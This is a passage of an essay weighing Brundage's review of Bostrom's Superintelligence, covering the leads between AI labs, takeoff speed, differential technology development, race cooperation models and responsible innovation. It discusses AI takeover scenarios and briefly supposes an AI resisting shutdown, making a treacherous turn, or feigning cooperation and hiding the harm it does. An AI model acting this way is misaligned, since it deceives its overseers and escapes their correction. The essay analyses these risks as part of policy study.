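The gap between the leader and its closest rival matters more to Bostrom's argument. That October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on Epoch's general index, with Google closer to the front than at any time since February. Anthropic then took the lead with Claude Fable 5.2, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave a record 174 points in November. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October. No company has a publicly known lead that is close to decisive.

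The leading companies have stronger models in private. Raschka notes that they may have reached the scores in his comparison before releasing anything, so the true gaps could be longer. Countries may matter as well as companies. Bostrom expected that a government that saw an intelligence explosion coming might take control of the projects, and one that combined several laboratories would have more resources than any of them alone. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But Kimi is a Chinese model, so the large American advantage in computing power has not produced a proportionally long lead.

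Today's gaps are also weak evidence of what would happen if AI took over more of the research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all race more likely. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* finds that few people still expect an explosion overnight, but considers one lasting months possible. In that case, a lead of three to six months would be about as long as the takeoff, so Bostrom's comparison of the two would not settle whether one project could take over.

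*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. A faster leader pulls away only if its rivals do not speed up too. Google's improved position in October suggests that Anthropic had not pulled away from Google by then, at least among released models.

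### Brundage's suspended judgment

Brundage reports the doubts of Hanson, Grace and Bengio without choosing between them. He thought nobody could settle the matter without a rigorous account of intelligence and its limits, which might never arrive. This requirement applies more to Bengio's wall of complexity than to Hanson's objection. Hanson does claim that intelligence consists of many modules, but much of his case concerns how innovations spread and who pays for them, which people can study without a theory of intelligence.

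In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson asks how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big jumps. He says the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and that the pattern is the same in every academic field. The performance of the best locomotives has also improved fairly smoothly since 1800. Citations are a poor measure of how much an idea improves a machine, but the question of how lumpy innovation is can at least be answered with evidence. Hanson said that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system could change his view.

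Suspending judgment on a takeover was reasonable in 2015 and still is, because nobody knows how long a takeoff would last. Brundage adds that the book's lessons about designing safe systems are useful "even if one dominant superintelligence does not rapidly arise". Hanson later challenged the urgency of that work. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he treats foom as the main reason to work on AI risk early. Without it, he told AI Impacts, people should usually wait until a problem takes concrete form, just as nobody in the year 1000 could usefully have founded a field to study nuclear war.

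If Hanson is right about this, both Bostrom's takeover scenario and Brundage's rejection of the null hypothesis are in doubt. But Hanson's case for waiting also relied on human-level AI being at least a century away, which now looks badly wrong. The concrete systems he wanted to wait for now exist, so even by his own standard it is time to do safety research.

### Which dangers need a dominant system?

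Bostrom's argument that one badly designed AI could cause human extinction depends on that AI becoming dominant. If a single AI controls the world, its goals determine the future and nobody can correct a mistake. If several systems of similar strength compete, people or other AIs might contain one that goes wrong, and developers could learn from the failure.

Bostrom's account of why an AI might go wrong does not depend on one AI becoming dominant. Any capable agent could have a badly chosen goal, or reasons to resist being switched off, however many rivals it has. An AI could also make a treacherous turn without a decisive advantage, but it would have more to fear from being found out, so it might pretend to be cooperative for longer, or do only as much harm as it could hide.

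AI could cause human extinction without a single dominant project if many systems shared the same fault. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI will not stop at human level, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that building them would be lethal. None of these claims requires one company to be ahead. Competition between such systems would protect people only if some of the systems had a reason to protect them.

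Other dangers could arise from rapid progress alone. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list AI takeover alongside highly destructive technologies, new competitive pressures and disruption to how people form their beliefs. Designing an AI's goals carefully would help with some of these, for example by making it refuse to help build a weapon. It would help less with competitive pressure, which can push companies and governments to hand decisions to AI systems even when those systems do exactly what they are asked.

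Hanson describes a still slower way to lose control. He writes that every generation has gradually given up the world to the next, and that people may do the same with their machines. He doubts that this is worth preventing. Anyone who wants to prevent it would need more than Bostrom's advice on goals, because it could happen even if no AI is badly designed.

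## What Brundage found missing in Bostrom's strategy

The last chapters of *Superintelligence* move from the design of a single system to what governments, companies and researchers should do. Brundage found the analysis there "lucid, but fairly abstract". He discussed three of Bostrom's prescriptions: influencing the order in which technologies arrive, getting AI projects to collaborate, and developing superintelligence for the common good. He didn't disagree with any of them, but he complained that someone who agreed with Bostrom would still not know what to do next.

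### Which technologies should come first?

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that could cause human extinction, and speed up those that reduce such risks. Scientists often object that blocking research is futile because someone else will do it anyway, though Bostrom notes that they rarely say this when a government offers them more money. It matters who gets a technology first and what else exists by then, even if people will eventually develop every possible technology. For example, Sandberg's chapter on the principle, *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that the New World might have escaped its great epidemics if people had invented vaccines before long sea voyages began.

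Brundage thought the principle "hard to disagree with" but found little in the book about which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how. His example is brain emulation, which Bostrom discusses at length without reaching a firm conclusion.

Emulations might keep human motives, which sounds safer than an AI with a goal like counting blades of grass, although people can be cruel and untrustworthy. But research on emulation might instead lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which copies some of the brain's mechanisms without a person's motives. Bostrom thinks this would probably be more dangerous than other AI. Even if emulation succeeded, people would still face a second transition, because AI would eventually outperform the emulations. The emulations might help people prepare for it. If the leading project were six months ahead and its emulations ran 100,000 times as fast as a human brain, they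 would have 50,000 years of thinking time before any rival emulations existed.

Some invented numbers show why Bostrom could not decide. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. Emulation carries a 15% risk, but the emulations then cut the risk from AI by a third, to 20%. The total risk with emulation first is 32%, slightly worse than 30%. If the risk from AI is instead 60% and the emulations cut it to 40%, the total is 49%, much better than 60%. Bostrom therefore thinks promoting emulation makes most sense for people who are very pessimistic about controlling AI. They would also have to be not very worried about neuromorphic AI and expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time.

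Brundage's complaint about "which" technologies is a little harsh, because Bostrom does reach tentative conclusions about technologies other than AI. He thinks faster computer hardware is probably bad, since it brings AI sooner and lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built. He thinks making people more intelligent is probably good, because controlling AI depends more on insight than on experience. He would rather have superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, since a superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology but not the other way round.

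Brundage's complaint that Bostrom says too little about how to carry out his strategy is fair. Bostrom admits that hardware progress, for example, seems difficult to influence much. He thinks it is still useful to know whether we should want more or less of something, in case someone later finds a way to change it.

Even Bostrom's tentative conclusions depend on disputed judgments about other risks. *Superintelligence 27* (2015), from the reading group Grace wrote for, reports Kenzi Amodei's objection to his conclusion about hardware. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but no sign of alien civilisations, so something must usually stop life from spreading through space. If that obstacle still lies ahead of us, it is probably not a rogue superintelligence, which would spread as visibly as the civilisation that built it. We should then worry less about AI and more about other risks, which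 weakens the case for delaying AI.

Bostrom's position had also changed. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) quotes the 2002 paper in which Bostrom introduced the term. In that paper, Bostrom lists superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting and says that it is desirable to get it early. By 2014 he saw strong reasons to prefer a later date, chiefly that people would have more time to learn how to control it. A government that followed his advice in both years would have had to reverse its AI policy.

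Nielsen gives other cases on which well-informed people disagree. For example, a missile shield protects a country from attack but could also tempt it to strike first. He wonders whether the category is defined well enough to help with decisions about new technologies, as it was meant to. This makes Brundage's question harder than it looks. It may be impossible to write a list that stays correct for long, though Brundage writes as if Bostrom had left one out.

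### From a principle to a policy

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that funders and regulators look for three kinds of technology that could reduce a particular risk. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as the locks on nuclear weapons do. A defensive technology reduces the harm without modifying the risky technology, and a substitute does the same job with less danger. Solar power is a substitute for fossil fuels, and a good example of what persistent support can achieve. Early panels were too expensive to compete, but Sandberg, a co-author, reports that their price has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled.

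Slowing a technology down is usually harder. Sandberg's examples suggest that bans work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide. A 1995 international protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many parties have a say. The United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, but code crossed borders too easily.

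Advanced AI meets some of both sets of conditions. Its data centres are enormous and easy to find, but demand for AI is huge, and several governments and companies would have to agree. Sandberg puts more hope in speeding up research on AI safety. A single funder can start a useful project, while a ban can fail if one party defects. He also warns that the approach works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict, and AI is one of them.

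William MacAskill applies the principle to different kinds of AI in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (2026). He worries most about AI that can do AI research, because it could quickly turn a system that is easy to control into one that is not. He proposes that only an international project be allowed to train systems that use more than a set amount of computing power and are meant to automate AI research or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could build everything else. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to encourage AI that helps people cope with rapid change through abilities he calls "artificial wisdom", such as forecasting, analysing policies and finding treaties that benefit both sides.

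MacAskill describes the note as work in progress, but he specifies which technologies to slow down or speed up, and how. One reader asked how anyone would define AI that can meaningfully do AI research, and MacAskill admits that outsiders might retrain a permitted model into a forbidden one. He replies that governments ban financial fraud without being able to specify every form of it. He also expects companies to comply because they could still make large profits from AI that cannot do AI research. I doubt that the two kinds of AI can be separated so cleanly, since a model that is very good at ordinary programming, which companies sell, will also be useful for programming AI. And by late 2026 leading laboratories were already using AI to help develop its successors, so the rule would take away a tool they had come to rely on.

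### How could rival companies be made to cooperate?

Bostrom's second prescription is collaboration between AI projects. He explains why it is needed with a model of a race in which each team chooses how many precautions to take, knowing that they slow it down. If all the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so each ends up taking none. The danger is smaller if there are fewer teams, if skill matters more than skipping precautions, or if coming second is less bad. Bostrom recommends that competitors take financial stakes in each other to make coming second less bad.

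Brundage agreed with Bostrom that collaboration was critically important, but he asked how anyone could bring about cross-investment "in a competitive market economy" and how scientists and engineers could become more safety-conscious. The criticism is fair, because Bostrom gives good reasons for wanting cross-investment but does not explain why companies would agree to it.

Four years later Brundage was working at OpenAI and tried to answer the question himself. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each company expects to do better by defecting. To cooperate is to keep up an acceptable level of spending on safety, and to defect is to let it fall. Let p be the probability that the rival cooperates. Cooperation is rational for a company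 if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here a is the company's payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone, and d if both defect. The paper derives five conditions that favour cooperation: companies trust each other more (higher p), gain more from joint cooperation (higher a), lose less if the other side defects (higher b), gain less by defecting (lower c), and suffer more if both defect (lower d).

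For example, let a be 3, b be 0, c be 4 and d be 1. The left side is then 3p and the right side 3p + 1, so the company defects however much it trusts its rival, even though both companies would prefer 3 to 1. Trust alone cannot solve this problem, but a fine of more than 1 for defecting would.

With these payoffs, Bostrom's cross-investment would also make cooperation the better choice once each company owned more than a quarter of the other. If the two swap a third of their shares, a company that defects alone keeps only two thirds of its winnings, or 2.67, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. A company that cooperates while its rival defects gets a third of the rival's winnings, or 1.33, which is more than the 1 it would get by defecting too.

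That is a very large stake, and companies that own so much of each other have less reason to compete on price or quality, the competition that antitrust law exists to protect. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on research, and that any joint research must comply with antitrust law. They leave open how far companies can coordinate on safety before they break that law.

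It recommends four milder strategies:

- correct false beliefs, such as the belief that safety risks can be ignored or that companies' interests conflict more than they do
- work together on shared problems, including safety research
- open more of AI development to outside scrutiny
- reward high safety standards, for example with early access to the newest computing power

The first and last relate to Brundage's earlier question about engineering cultures. Askell and colleagues note that researchers and activists had already made much of the field more aware of careless development by exposing biased algorithms in criminal justice and elsewhere. They also suggest publicly praising or criticising companies' behaviour. These are plausible ways to change a culture, but the paper has little evidence about how well they work against commercial pressure.

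The review's evidence from other industries points towards a role for government. Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but regulation, liability and customers make it expensive to sell a dangerous drug. Among voluntary schemes, the American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's programme, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties. If so, AI companies' promises to each other will probably not be enough. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, but left itself to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was.

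The advice to be more open is also in tension with Bostrom's model, in which the race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is behind has more reason to cut corners on safety. Companies could reconcile the two by disclosing their precautions while saying little about their progress, though it is hard to reveal one without the other. For example, Anthropic recently removed evidence from METR's report because it might help other developers.

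Cooperation is also least likely if AI develops very rapidly, which is the situation Bostrom feared most. Companies that deal with each other for many years can build trust and punish cheating, but Askell and colleagues note that rapid development makes the race more like a game played once, which weakens these incentives. Their paper explains the problem more precisely than Bostrom's book does, but it doesn't offer a plan either. They write that "detailed, long-term policy prescriptions would be premature". Bostrom could have given the same defence against Brundage's review.

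More recent proposals involve cooperation between governments rather than companies. Forethought's *Article Series* (2026) uses Intelsat, the international organisation that built a shared network of communications satellites, as one model for developing human-level AI. The preferred option in another note in the series is a coalition of democratic governments, with interim rules, large benefits for countries outside it and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Such a coalition would presumably exclude China, so the benefits would have to be attractive enough to keep a capable competitor from racing.

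### Whose values, and who decides?

Under Bostrom's common good principle, people should build superintelligence only to benefit humanity as a whole, and it should serve "widely shared ideals". Brundage thought the principle was worth instilling in AI researchers but doubted it was much of an advance, because people had long been calling for values to shape the design and governance of technology. He cited David Guston's 2014 introduction to the new *Journal of Responsible Innovation* and a forthcoming chapter of his own on AI. He was defending his own field here, since a research network, the Virtual Institute for Responsible Innovation, supported his work on the review.

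Responsible innovation is the study of how to build social values into new technology during its development. According to *Safe-by-Design in Engineering*, research should follow society's needs and values, and researchers should anticipate problems, reflect on their assumptions and respond to what they learn. For example, a company developing an AI to diagnose illness would ask patients and nurses, while it could still change the design, which mistakes worried them most.

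In a chapter for the OECD, Winickoff and Pfotenhauer describe three ways to do this. The public can help set research priorities, developers and users can try out a technology together in test beds, and engineers can write values into technical standards.

Bostrom's principle is about who should benefit from superintelligence, while responsible innovation focuses more on who takes part in the decisions, and when. The difference matters because "widely shared ideals" are of little use until someone decides which ideals those are. Brundage adds that AI already affected billions of people every day, so designing and governing it more democratically might be important "regardless of whether superintelligence comes to fruition". A government could act on this without first settling the arguments about takeoff, which is a practical advantage over most of Bostrom's proposals.

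Brundage leaves out a concrete suggestion that Bostrom makes in support of the principle. A company could adopt a "windfall clause", promising that any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year, would go to humanity as a whole. The promise would cost very little unless the company succeeded beyond all normal expectations. Askell and colleagues later mentioned such agreements as a way to make races less severe, because losing matters less if the winner has to share.

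Democratic control would not necessarily make AI safer, because an electorate could well choose more speed than Bostrom thinks wise. He points out that nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless technology greatly extends human life. People who care mainly about themselves and those around them may therefore want superintelligence quickly, even at some risk to later generations, who cannot vote. *Superintelligence 27* partly answers this by noting that people with a reasonable chance of a very long life also have more to lose from a catastrophe.

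Responsible innovation also depends on developers being willing to use it. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues that applying it systematically could prevent or reduce most of the risks to international security from civilian AI that the institute examines. That may be true, but a company in the race Bostrom describes would fall behind if it stopped to consult the public and its rivals did not. Responsible innovation therefore needs a way to get developers to cooperate, as Bostrom's strategy does.

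Bostrom returned to policy in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018), where Brundage is among the many people thanked for comments. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change a person's policies, whatever that person's values are now. They compare the result to a vector field, a map with an arrow at each point showing which way to move. Someone who cares a lot about economic equality and someone who cares little start from different points, but both may have reason to move in the same direction. Both would also want more effort to go into AI safety than they would in ordinary circumstances, because the possible losses are so large. This approach handles disagreement about values more carefully than the common good principle does, but it is no more concrete. They write that developing actual policy options "will require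 further work".

Differential technological development has since become part of responsible innovation, the field that Brundage thought Bostrom had neglected. Sandbrink and colleagues present it as one way to generate options, which people should then weigh against other considerations. In *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, they explain that they kept a version of Bostrom's term because it seemed to fit the responsible innovation literature best. They had changed their minds by 2024, when a journal published the paper as *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

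Brundage moved steadily towards practical questions. The publications listed by CSPO, his consortium at Arizona State, include a co-authored 2014 book on government and energy innovation and a 2016 workshop paper on modelling progress in AI. In 2018 he was the first author of a report on the malicious use of AI and how to prevent it. His 2019 paper with Askell and Hadfield suggests some steps a company could take at once, such as explaining its decisions to release a model, letting outsiders visit the laboratory and paying people who find faults. It also describes an experiment then under way at OpenAI, which was releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages and sharing it early with a few research partners because of concerns about safety and security.
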